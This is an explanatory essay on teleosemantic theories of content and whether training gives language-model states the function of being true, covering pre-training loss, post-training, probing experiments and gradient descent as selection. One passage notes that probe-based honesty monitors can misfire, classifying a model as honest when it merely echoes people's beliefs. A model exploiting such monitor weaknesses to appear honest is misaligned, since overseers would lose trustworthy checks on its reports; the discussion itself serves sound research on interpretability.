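# Can training give a neural network's internal states the function of being true? Teleosemantic accounts

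## What teleosemantics claims and how language models are trained

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, can represent something else, correctly or incorrectly. On all versions, what a state represents depends at least partly on its function, in roughly the sense in which a heart has the function of pumping blood. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and others developed the idea in the 1980s with animals and people in mind. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case. Training, rather than a programmer, shapes their internal states, using existing text, people's ratings and automatic checks of answers. Philosophers disagree about whether this process gives any of those states a function, and about whether any such function is the function of being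 true.

### Content, error and function

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains content through truth conditions. A representation divides the ways the world might be into those that make it true and those that do not. On a cold, sunny day, a belief that today is sunny is true but a belief that today is hot is false, so a belief's truth depends on its content as well as on the weather. The physical item that carries a content is called its vehicle, which may be a group of neurons in a brain or a pattern of numerical activity in a neural network.

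A printed sentence has content because readers understand it. Papineau points out that the readers' thoughts also have content, and that explaining it by further thoughts that interpret them would lead to an endless regress. Some states must therefore have content without an interpreter. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether its internal states have such content, since readers will find meaning in its output whatever happens inside it.

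Thoughts can be false, which makes their meaning hard to explain by correlation alone, though correlation is an obvious place to start. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke, there is usually fire causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that this kind of meaning, unlike thought, cannot be false. If a child's spots mean measles in this sense, the child has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" and the corresponding thought mean what they do whether or not Colleen is ill.

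Suppose, then, that a state represents whatever causes it. Joan has an internal state that cats normally trigger, and one evening, in bad light, a small fox triggers it. Intuitively, she has mistaken the fox for a cat. On the causal theory she has made no mistake, because foxes are now among the state's causes and its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox". The same reasoning applies to any apparent error, so the theory leaves no room for error at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Restricting the theory to causes that operate under normal conditions excludes the fox, but it doesn't exclude every unwanted cause. Even in good light, a cat affects Joan's brain only through an image on her retina, and the theory gives no reason why the state should be about the cat and not the image. Language models raise much the same problem, because the things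 a text describes affect the model only through the text.

Functions help explain error because an item can have a function that it fails to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Most teleosemanticists explain an item's function by its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral hearts to spread, so only the pumping explains why there are hearts now. An effect that explains an item's presence in this way is its selected function, and the past process through which the effect led to the item's presence is its selection history. Many authors hold that learning within a single lifetime can give items functions, as evolution does. If Joan's state has the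 function of occurring when there is a cat, and a fox triggers it, the state is a misrepresentation, which means that its content does not fit how things are. This standard of correctness is a historical fact and does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

On a teleosemantic account, a signal can mean something that doesn't usually cause it. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of the calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up in response to it saved monkeys only when an eagle was there.

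Appealing to functions makes error possible, but which events count as errors depends on which function an item has. This difficulty recurs in the argument about language models. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-poor mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held near the water can draw them up to their deaths. Dretske observed that we can describe the magnets' function in two ways. If it is to point to oxygen-poor mud, the bar magnet caused a misrepresentation. If it is to point along the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky.

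### Information, content and the function of being true

In machine learning, "representation" usually means any internal encoding that helps a model learn or perform. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that usage in engineering but argue that it cannot support claims about what a model's states are about. People tend to use the word to make three separate claims.

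The weakest claim about an internal state is that it carries information about something, meaning that the two vary together reliably enough for an observer to infer one from the other. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some feature from a network's activity. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of grammatical number. If a probe can tell from the activity whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural, the activity carries that information. Researchers can then erase the information, and if the model starts to write verbs that disagree with their subjects, it was using what they erased. Millière and Buckner say that even together, these two results do not show that the state can be *wrong* about the subject. Showing that requires a theory on which the state is supposed to track number,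 and they look to a history of selection as the basis for one.

The stronger claim is that a state has content about the world, which means that some condition outside language, such as whether a city is a capital, determines whether the state is correct.

A state can have such content without having the function of being true. Hopes, fears and conjectures have truth conditions, as Papineau says, but nobody offers them as accounts of how things are, and a false conjecture may still have served its purpose. There are many similar cases in language models. For example, a model continuing a story about a tourist who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia might form a state with that content to write the tourist's next line. The state would be false but working as it should. A state has a truth-directed function only if its job is to match how things are, so that it fails when it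 is false.

### How a language model learns

A language model consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the internal states in dispute are patterns among these activations. The last layer assigns every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights so that these probabilities fit a body of text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words long.

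One step goes as follows. A passage in the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The network receives the first five words and gives, say, 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.1 to everything else (treating each city's name as a single token). A training program then compares this with the word that really comes next and calculates the loss:

loss = −log *p*

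Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36. The loss would have been 1.61 for a probability of 0.2, 4.61 for 0.01, and zero for 1.

The program next works out how a slight change to each weight in the network would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The effect is easiest to see at the output, where the model computes each token's probability from its score. The loss changes with a token's score at a rate of *p* − 1 for the actual next token and *p* for any other token, where *p* is that token's probability. The rate is −0.3 for "Canberra" and +0.2 for "Sydney", so raising the score of "Canberra" and lowering that of "Sydney" reduces the loss. Weights deeper in the network also change, according to how they contributed to the scores. As Coelho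 Mollo and Millière (2023) summarize the result in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the correct token becomes more probable in that context and the others become less probable.

In this setting, "correct" means only "the one in the text". If the passage had come from a forum post that mistakenly ended in "Sydney", the loss would have been 1.61 and the update would have made "Sydney" more probable. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes that when the most likely continuation is false, its falsehood has no effect on pre-training, which therefore does not select against it. Suppose, for example, that in certain contexts the text continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the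 true answer 0.99 and the false one 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, more than twice as high.

Developers then put the model through several kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on a smaller, curated set of prompts and good responses, which trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. In preference tuning, people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the version Williams describes, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its ratings to update the model further. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and software compares the answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. The updates make successful attempts more likely, without a person having to judge each response.

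### One state and three possible contents

Suppose a trained model has an internal state S that is active when a prompt asks for Australia's capital. Strengthening S makes the model more likely to write "Canberra", while suppressing it makes "Sydney" more likely. S is hypothetical but plausible. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which models answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to their activations. When the experimenters added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often pushed the output towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China or Mogadishu for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

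Australia is a good test because its largest city is not its capital. Williams thinks "Australia" probably appears in text with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", as "Nigeria" does with "Lagos", so word statistics can favour a city that is not the capital. S has three candidate contents. On the text reading, it represents that "Canberra" is the likely next word. On the judgement reading, it represents that people would judge "Canberra" to be the right answer. On the world reading, it represents that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

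Ordinarily all three are correct together, but when text, opinion and fact disagree, some can be correct while others are wrong. In Williams's example of text differing from fact, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital even though it correctly predicts the likely next word. The table applies this case to Australia and adds others. S favours "Canberra" in all of them.

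| Circumstances | Text reading | Judgement reading | World reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geography textbook, with the facts as they are | correct | correct | correct |
| A forum where posters usually write "Sydney" as a running joke | incorrect | correct | correct |
| An accurate encyclopedia, at a time when most people have come to believe it is Sydney | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Australia has just moved its capital to Melbourne and the news has not spread | correct | correct | incorrect |

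S could be the same in every row, with the same activations and the same push towards "Canberra", so inspecting it at one moment won't show which column gives its content. A teleosemanticist instead asks which of the three matches explains why training produced S.

The answer matters for judging whether a model believes what it writes or reports it honestly. A person reports honestly when they say what they take to be true. Checking a model for honesty in the same sense would require finding an internal state with content about the world and comparing it with the output. If S has only text content, a mismatch between S and the output shows that the model wrote an unlikely word, and so far there is nothing the model takes to be true about Australia that it could report or conceal. If S has world content, it is a candidate for a belief, but it may not be one. In a later post about their paper,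 Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content and still lack a mind or any understanding of language.

Researchers using current methods to find such states can easily mistake one content for another. Millière and Buckner cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. On the negations of the statements used in training, the probes did worse than chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples, perhaps being the sort of simple positive sentence that appears on Wikipedia. Judgement content would be harder to detect, because what people judge true and what is true coincide on almost any set of statements that people have labelled. A monitor built on such a state would classify a model as honest whenever the model told people what they already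 thought, even when they were wrong.

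## How Millikan, Dretske, Neander and Shea derive content from function

Teleosemanticists agree that content depends on function, but they disagree about whether the relevant function is that of the mechanism that makes a state, the mechanism that uses it, or the system as a whole. The usual test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system sends a signal that triggers the tongue, and the frog usually gets a fly, which is food. The signal might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing. These readings usually agree, just as the three readings of state S agree on a geography textbook, but they differ in unusual cases.

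| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small, edible beetle | incorrect | correct | correct |
| A rolling pellet | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| An experimenter's hand | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

### Content from use

Ruth Millikan concludes that the signal means food by asking what the frog does with it. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer, the mechanism that makes it, to a consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the two to work together. They can be whole animals, as in Papineau's example of vervet monkeys, where the monkey that gives the alarm is the producer and the monkeys that hear it are the consumers. Inside the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor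 mechanisms that fire the tongue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one of Millikan's own examples to show how to find the content. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive. The diving beavers are the consumers, so the first step is to establish what diving in response to a splash is for. Past dives helped beavers survive by getting them away from danger. The next step is to establish what had to be true on those occasions for the dive to help in that way. There had to be danger near the splash at the time, so this is what the splash represents. As with the vervets' eagle call, this could be the content even if most splashes were false alarms.

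The splash belongs to a family of signals, since a splash at another time or place means danger at that time or place. Honey bee dances form a richer family, in which the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Bees that follow a dance find food only if this correspondence holds. Millikan calls the correspondence a mapping rule, and it gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Such a dance can also have what Millikan (1989) calls a derived function, which a new item has if it comes from an older device that normally does its own job by making items of that kind. In *A Bet With Peacocke* (1995), Millikan observes that many people are surprised that something entirely new can have a function defined by evolutionary history. Derived functions matter for language models because the exact activations that a new question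 produces may never have occurred in training.

In the frog's case, the consumer's job is to feed the frog. Tongue-darting fed frogs in the past when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means that there is food. Light and retinal images don't feed frogs, so the theory also explains why the signal is about something in the pond rather than the frog's eye.

Besides food, a successful snap required oxygen and gravity, but the frog's signal surely doesn't mean that there is oxygen. Defenders of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, whereas oxygen is present whether the signal occurs or not. The absence of infection and of crows is harder to exclude from the content. Karen Neander argued that snapping at an infected fly, or with a crow nearby, didn't help ancestral frogs, so on Millikan's theory the signal should mean something like "uninfected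 food with no crow about". Millikan answered that the signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that matched such a specific condition. The system would then have to be sensitive to signs of infection and crows, and it isn't.

That answer relies on the producer, although many readers had taken Millikan to derive content from the consumer alone. Nicholas Shea had proposed adding an explicit input condition, requiring simple representations to carry correlational information. Millikan replied that commentators had overlooked one central feature of her position and that she had explained another confusingly.

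### Content from causes and information

Fred Dretske started from the information that a state carries. On his definition, a state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A state can indicate only what is so, which means indication alone can't explain how a state could be wrong. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and in his later work this function comes from learning. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Before training, some state in its brain already indicates that the light is on but doesn't influence pressing. Conditioning makes that state cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. The state then has the function of indicating that the light is on, and it misrepresents if something else triggers it.

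The frog fits this account badly because evolution connected its signal to its tongue, and Dretske came to hold that only learning gives a state the kind of content that can explain behaviour. Even without that requirement, a signal that pellets sometimes trigger doesn't strictly indicate either flies or food. If the background conditions exclude pellets, the signal indicates flies, food, small dark things and a pattern of light on the retina all at once. The magnetic bacteria posed the same problem, which Dretske tried to solve by requiring that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If a frog could also learn to detect flies by their buzz, their smell and so on without limit, no fixed list of sights, sounds and smells would cover everything its state responded to. The state's function would then be to indicate flies rather than the items on a list.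 Philosophers still dispute whether this works, and it seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses.

Neander also looks to inputs, specifically to causes. On her theory, a visual system can have the function of responding to something by going into a certain state, and the state then represents that thing. The fly, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all cause the frog's signal. Neander selects among these causes by asking which response was a means to which. Evolution favoured responding to the light because that was a way of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so the signal represents the object, but only as small, dark and moving. Evolution cannot have favoured the frog's eye for responding to nutritional value, because the eye isn't causally sensitive to it.

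On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no visual mistake, though it gets no food. Visual mistakes are still possible, since frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander argues that this is the content vision science needs, because standard explanations of sight start with an object's visible features and only later get to its deeper properties.

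Millikan and Neander differ over whether a state is about what triggers it or about what makes the response to it worthwhile. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show how the two answers can differ. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Those kimu now climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the rising sun, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Evolution favoured the mutation only because it helped the kimu avoid the snorf. On Neander's theory the state represents red, whereas on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thought Millikan's reading implausible, since the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. Carolyn Price replied that avoiding snorf is a better reason for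 climbing a hill than seeing something red.

A language model is in some ways like the kimu. Text triggers its internal states, but its responses succeed in training when they achieve a low loss, win a rater's approval or pass a test.

### Content from success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what the whole system achieves. To be what he calls a task function, an outcome must meet two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant's closing of its flowers fails this condition if only a change in temperature triggers it, but just meets it if a change in light does too. Second, the outcome must have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its own contribution to keeping the system in existence. Shea also allows a designer's purpose to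 take the place of this history.

Content then comes from whatever relation between the system's internal states and the world explains how the system achieves the outcome. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Williams describes a well-known example of structural correspondence, the rat's place cells, each most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so the connections among the cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest path to a goal.

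Structural correspondences are common, so Shea's theory counts only those that help explain success. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The match doesn't help explain how the frog feeds itself, so the patterns don't represent asteroids. Williams reports Shea's view that the frog's habit of snapping at little black flying things persisted because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed at its task. Shea agrees with Millikan and disagrees with Neander about the pellet, but "flies, or nutritious objects" doesn't settle the beetle case.

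### Functional indeterminacy

Jerry Fodor concluded from the frog example that functions cannot determine content. Suppose that in some pond all the flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can then describe the frog's detector as having either function. If content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

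Part of the difficulty remains even if flies and other dark specks are made to occur separately. Neander gives the example of a herd of antelope with an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground. The richer summer pasture there made them healthier and more likely to breed. All of these effects helped to spread the new haemoglobin, so they all seem to belong to its function. The frog's detector likewise helped by responding to specks, getting them caught and getting the frog fed.

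Millikan's principle picks out the link in this chain that the consumer depends on, and Neander's picks out the one that the producer can detect. Nicholas Agar combines them, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, which makes the content something like "fly". Others accept the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett considers it harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it doesn't extend to human beliefs. Papineau used to doubt that creatures without beliefs and desires have determinate contents, but he has since dropped that view.

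These principles settle the matter only for someone who accepts the theory behind them. The theorists agree about the frog's history but still assign its signal different contents. Likewise, even a complete record of a network's training would not settle what S represents unless we also chose a theory. But the record would help more than the frog's history does in Fodor's pond, where every speck is a fly. In training data, likely text, opinion and fact differ at least sometimes, and a developer can build data in which they differ more often.

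### Consumers, behaviour and success in a network

Applying any of these theories to S requires identifying what each part of the network does. Millikan, Dretske and Shea all hold that learning can confer functions, and we will assume for now that training can too. In the experiment on capitals by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, certain layers added the vector that turned a country into its capital. If S arises at such a layer, the layers up to that point are its producer, and the later layers, which turn S into a score for "Canberra", are its consumers. The labels are relative, because a middle layer consumes what earlier layers produce and produces what later layers consume. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce a single loss, so they meet Millikan's requirement that one process has shaped producer and consumer to cooperate.

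A probe may be able to read S even if no layer consumes it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a system could easily use from information that it does use. A simple decoder may be able to recover the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain activity, even though the rat finds its food without using that information. Conversely, the signals leaving the retina carry information about what an object is, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. To find the consumers of S, researchers have to alter S and trace which later activations change.

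Behaviour is harder to identify in a network than in a frog. It might be the probability that the model gives to "Canberra", writing the word, or the effect of the answer on a reader. Shea's outcomes can include both actions and their consequences, but a process can stabilise an outcome only if the outcome affects that process. In pre-training, the training program measures only the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Later training stages assess whole responses.

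The choice of task also determines what counts as success, and so what counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues use this to avoid the disjunction problem. If the task of a face-sensitive brain region is to identify other people, its response to an electrical outlet is a mistake, and we need not say that the region represents "a face or an outlet". Researchers can suppose a task for an experiment, but on a teleosemantic account the system's history has to determine the task.

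With these roles assigned, a researcher following Millikan would ask what effect of the later layers explains why training left them as they are. In pre-training, that effect was reducing the loss. S belongs to a family of states that includes one for France and Paris and one for Poland and Warsaw, and the researcher would then look for the mapping rule for this family that explains how the later layers reduced the loss in the past. One candidate rule pairs each state with the country's capital, and another pairs it with the word that usually comes next.

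The computer's power supply was also necessary for those reductions, but it was on with or without S, so it is no more part of the content than oxygen is in the frog's case. The forum where "Sydney" is a running joke is more like the infected fly, since a push towards "Canberra" there would have raised the loss. Millikan excluded infection from the frog's content because the frog's eye cannot detect it. But a language model can often detect from the surrounding text that a forum is joking, so "and this is not a joke" may belong to the content of S. If S is the same on the forum as elsewhere and only the later layers respond to the joke, Millikan's reply still works.

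Dretske's definition has an odd result for S. Canberra was the capital throughout training, so on the plainest reading the probability that it is the capital is one whatever state the network is in, and every state indicates this fact. The country mentioned in the text did vary, so the theory applies better to the whole family of states, if its members vary with the capital of the country in question. To find something like the rat's conditioning, a researcher could examine copies of the model saved during training and look for a stage at which these states already varied with the capital but hardly affected the output. If they later came to control the output *because* they varied in that way, they would have the function that Dretske describes, provided they also met his requirement that the probability be one. That requirement is hard to meet for a system that learns from inconsistent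 text.

Neander's theory is about perception and does not fit S well. A request in the prompt for the name of Australia's capital causes S, so her theory suggests that S represents only that the text contains this request, which is not one of the three candidate readings. The next word cannot cause S because it comes later. The fact that Canberra is the capital helped cause the training text, and therefore the weights, but the network does not respond to that fact when it processes a particular prompt. The theory is a better fit for states in early layers that respond to features of the input, such as a plural subject.

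Shea's theory doesn't require a clean division between producers and consumers, so it suits a highly interconnected network. To apply it, a researcher would have to show that the model names capitals correctly across many countries and wordings, that training stabilised this outcome, and that S contributes to it through a relation that explains the success. For structural correspondences, Williams breaks the last step into two questions, one of which is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relations among states such as S. Slight differences in neurons' colours may happen to match some pattern in the world, but they fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to them. The experiment on capitals is some evidence that the relation between a country's state and its capital's state affects later processing.

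The other question is whether the model succeeds because these relations match real capitals or because they match patterns in text. The answer depends on what counts as success, which Williams determines from the model's training. For a model that has only been pre-trained, success is producing likely continuations. Preference tuning can add the task of giving appropriate answers, including true ones.

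### Whether teleosemantics takes representation for granted

All four theories assign content to states that already help guide a system's output. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to use its states in this way. Wu's question is how anything becomes a representation at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussions of teleosemantics have tended to neglect this question and focus on what a given representation represents. Wu defines a representation as a state that stands for something, that the system uses in a way sensitive to what it stands for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards, not only an observer's.

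Wu accepts that natural selection can begin without representations, but sees a problem with the consumers, the mechanisms that use a state to guide behaviour. Selection gives a state content only if the state has consumers. In Wu's view, a system that uses its states as guides already represents things. If its origin is explained by the selection of an earlier system that also used its states as guides, that earlier system still has to be explained.

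Wu considers the reply that teleosemantics is no worse than other theories, since every theory takes something for granted. Classical geneticists, for example, took genes for granted and left their chemistry to others. Wu answers that these geneticists were not trying to explain genes, whereas using consumers of representations to explain the first representation is like using genetic replication to explain the first replicator.

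The argument works only if "use" already involves content, and teleosemanticists can deny this. In a distant ancestor of the frog, a dark speck may have happened to trigger a signal, which happened to trigger a snap. The mechanism that produced the snap could depend on the signal without the signal meaning anything. The snaps brought in food, the arrangement spread, and the signals of the ancestor's descendants acquired a function. On this view, using a state as a representation is just depending on it, with the right history. Wu needs to show that this account leaves something out, and the regress doesn't do so, because mere dependence involves no earlier representation.

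The reply is more persuasive for a trained network, because we know how the network began. Its weights start out close to random, but engineers have already connected its layers, so changing an early activation changes the output. Training then alters the earlier and later layers until some early states affect the output in ways that reduce the loss. We can describe this process without assuming that any state of the network represents something before training gives it a function. The engineers had thoughts about what they were building, but Wu requires only that an explanation not assume representations in the system whose first representations it is meant to explain.

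Wu can still ask why dependence and a training history should be enough for representation. Wu contrasts representations with statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and argues that even a very complex encoding need not represent what the text is about. We can't tell from a description of the weights alone which of the two a network has. Wu suggests that one sign of representation is that a system keeps tracking content where content and the statistics of text diverge, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models tended to fail at such points. Those studies tested models that are now old, and Wu doesn't claim the results prove that the models lack representations. The models could also reason poorly because later layers make bad use of a state that has content about the world.

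## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection that confers functions

Millikan, Dretske and Shea all allow learning to confer functions, but their standard case is an animal that tries something and gets food or pain as a result. In pre-training, a program calculates which way to shift each of a language model's weights and shifts it, without the model trying anything out. This procedure is called gradient descent. If it confers no functions, pre-training gives S no content on any theory that derives content from a history of selection, however closely S varies with the capital of the country in question.

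### Copying and retention

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, finds two requirements in Millikan's definition of a function, copying and selection. One thing is a copy of another if it resembles the original because of how the original was, so that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy. Photocopies and genes meet this test, but a child's left arm does not, since parents who had each lost their left arm would still have a child with two arms. Hearts qualify indirectly, because the genes that build them have the function of doing so. Copying alone isn't enough. The Earth's position this year would be correspondingly different if its position and velocity last year had been different, but its position has no function. Millikan therefore also requires that the item's ancestors did something more often than things without its character did,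 and that this difference helps explain why the item exists.

A network's weights arguably pass the copying test. An update keeps nearly all of a weight's old value, so if the old value had been different, the new one would have been too. S itself doesn't last from one prompt to the next. The weights produce it afresh each time, roughly as genes produce a new heart in each generation. It is harder to say whether there was any selection.

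Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, drops the copying requirement. On this generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that led it to reproduce more, or to last longer, than others in its population. The theory is meant for cases like reading. A region in the brains of literate people responds to strings of letters that follow the spelling rules of their language, and writing is too recent for evolution to have shaped the region to do this. Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but some survive at the expense of others. When Hubel and Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months, connections from the open eye displaced those from the covered one, and most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse doesn't explain the loss, because kittens reared in total darkness kept cells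 that responded to both eyes.

Roloff discusses a simpler example from Garson's later work. An octopus has a neuron that fires when it sees a crab. One of the neuron's synapses leads to attack and another, equally strong, leads to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and pain signals weaken the attack synapse. The retreat synapse lasts because it causes retreat, so causing retreat is its function.

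Garson denies that all learning works in this way. In what neuroscientists call neural construction, two neurons that often fire together form a stronger connection, without any rival connection losing out. Garson thinks construction can amplify existing functions but cannot create new ones. If it could create them, nearly all synapses would have functions, including those that take part in an epileptic seizure, because activity tends to strengthen the synapses involved in it.

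Gradient descent resembles construction because it builds what the network needs instead of making many connections at random and removing the useless ones. But Garson's reason for denying that construction confers new functions doesn't apply to gradient descent. Construction strengthens an active connection whatever the consequences, whereas gradient descent strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which change lowers the loss. The network's parts also affect how training changes one another. Suppose two parts push the output towards "Canberra". The update to each is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of "Canberra", so if one part raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.99, the other's update shrinks to a thirtieth of its previous size.

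During training, one mechanism sometimes replaces another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. It later developed a general method, which mapped the numbers onto a circle, and then lost the memorised solution. This is close to what Garson means by differential retention, with the competition being between whole mechanisms.

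### Populations without clear boundaries

Garson's theory depends on the idea of a population. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness doesn't have the function of keeping rocks there. Garson says the rocks aren't a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Karen Neander replied by imagining the rocks in a pile, where the waves knock them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that in a pile of ten, most rocks never touch, so the pile is a poor example of a population. Roloff points out that in a pile of three, they may all touch.

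Peter Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, each improving its own chances in a way that reduces the others'. Roloff objects that this includes too much, since birds and crabs that hunt the same prey compete but belong to different populations. The octopus's two synapses compete with each other, but also with the neurons of rival octopuses, because the synapses will die if their own octopus starves. Garson needs a population that contains only the two synapses, and neither definition provides one.

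The difficulty is worse in a network, because training adjusts all the weights to reduce one loss. Almost any weight can affect the updates to almost any other, so by Garson's test the weights form an excellent population. But the test doesn't identify which rivals S outcompeted. In the modular addition experiment, we can name the rival only because researchers analyzed the network's internal workings and found it.

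Roloff also argues that functions based on persistence explain very little. Without reproduction nothing can spread, and what persists is a whole individual with nearly all its properties. A hard rock that lasts, for example, keeps its colour as well as its hardness. This objection is weaker against a network, because a network changes while it persists. We want to know why it came to have these weights and not others. Roloff's own restatement of Garson's view, in which earlier stages of an individual take the place of ancestors, suggests an answer. A weight may have its present value because earlier stages of the network had a lower loss when the weight was near that value.

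*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) develops a theory of selection for single systems of this kind. On this theory, selection requires that a system's features vary, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state's persistence resembles that of recent states. Arthur's model is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter. At one guess a second, finding a particular phrase by spinning all the wheels would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even with only one lock. Arthur counts gradient descent as another example. The weights change a lot when the loss is far from its minimum and only a little when it is near, so good settings last longer.

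Persistence alone is weak evidence that a weight has a function. A weight that has no effect on the output never receives an update from the loss, so it persists better than any useful weight. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight with no effect then fades, while a useful one stays large because updates from the loss counteract the shrinking. With decay, a weight's effect on the loss therefore helps explain why the weight is still there.

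Roloff would explain the octopus without appealing to a population, using Millikan's derived functions. Evolution gave the brain a mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to success, and a strengthened synapse derives its function from that mechanism. In machine learning, engineers copy training algorithms from project to project because the algorithms lower the loss. Lowering the loss could therefore be an algorithm's function on Millikan's definition, and the weights it produces could have derived functions. We would still need to work out what each part of the network contributes.

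### Frequencies and gradients

Natural selection changes how common existing variants are. Suppose half the finches on an island have beaks 1 cm long and half have beaks 2 cm long, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. In the next generation 60% have long beaks and the average length has risen from 1.5 to 1.6 cm, although each finch has the same length of beak as its parents. The Price equation, which biologists use to separate the sources of such a change, is

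change in average θ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w*Δθ)

Here θ is the trait, *w* is relative fitness, and Δθ is any change in the trait within a variant. The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is 0.1 for the finches, and the second term is zero.

Suppose one update moves a weight from 1.5 to 1.6. There is only one weight, so there is no spread of values and the covariance is zero. The second term then accounts for the whole change, which means that by this measure no selection occurred.

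Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, nevertheless finds a form common to natural selection and gradient descent. The Price equation's covariance term equals the variation in a population multiplied by the slope of fitness with respect to the trait. As a population clusters more tightly around its average, the slope approaches the gradient that a training program calculates for a single set of weights. Frank then replaces the variation with another factor that scales the step, which in gradient descent is a constant. The same form covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, which finds a minimum using a function's slope and curvature. Frank calls the law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. If having this form were enough to confer functions, the numbers stored in a calculator running Newton's method would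 have functions too.

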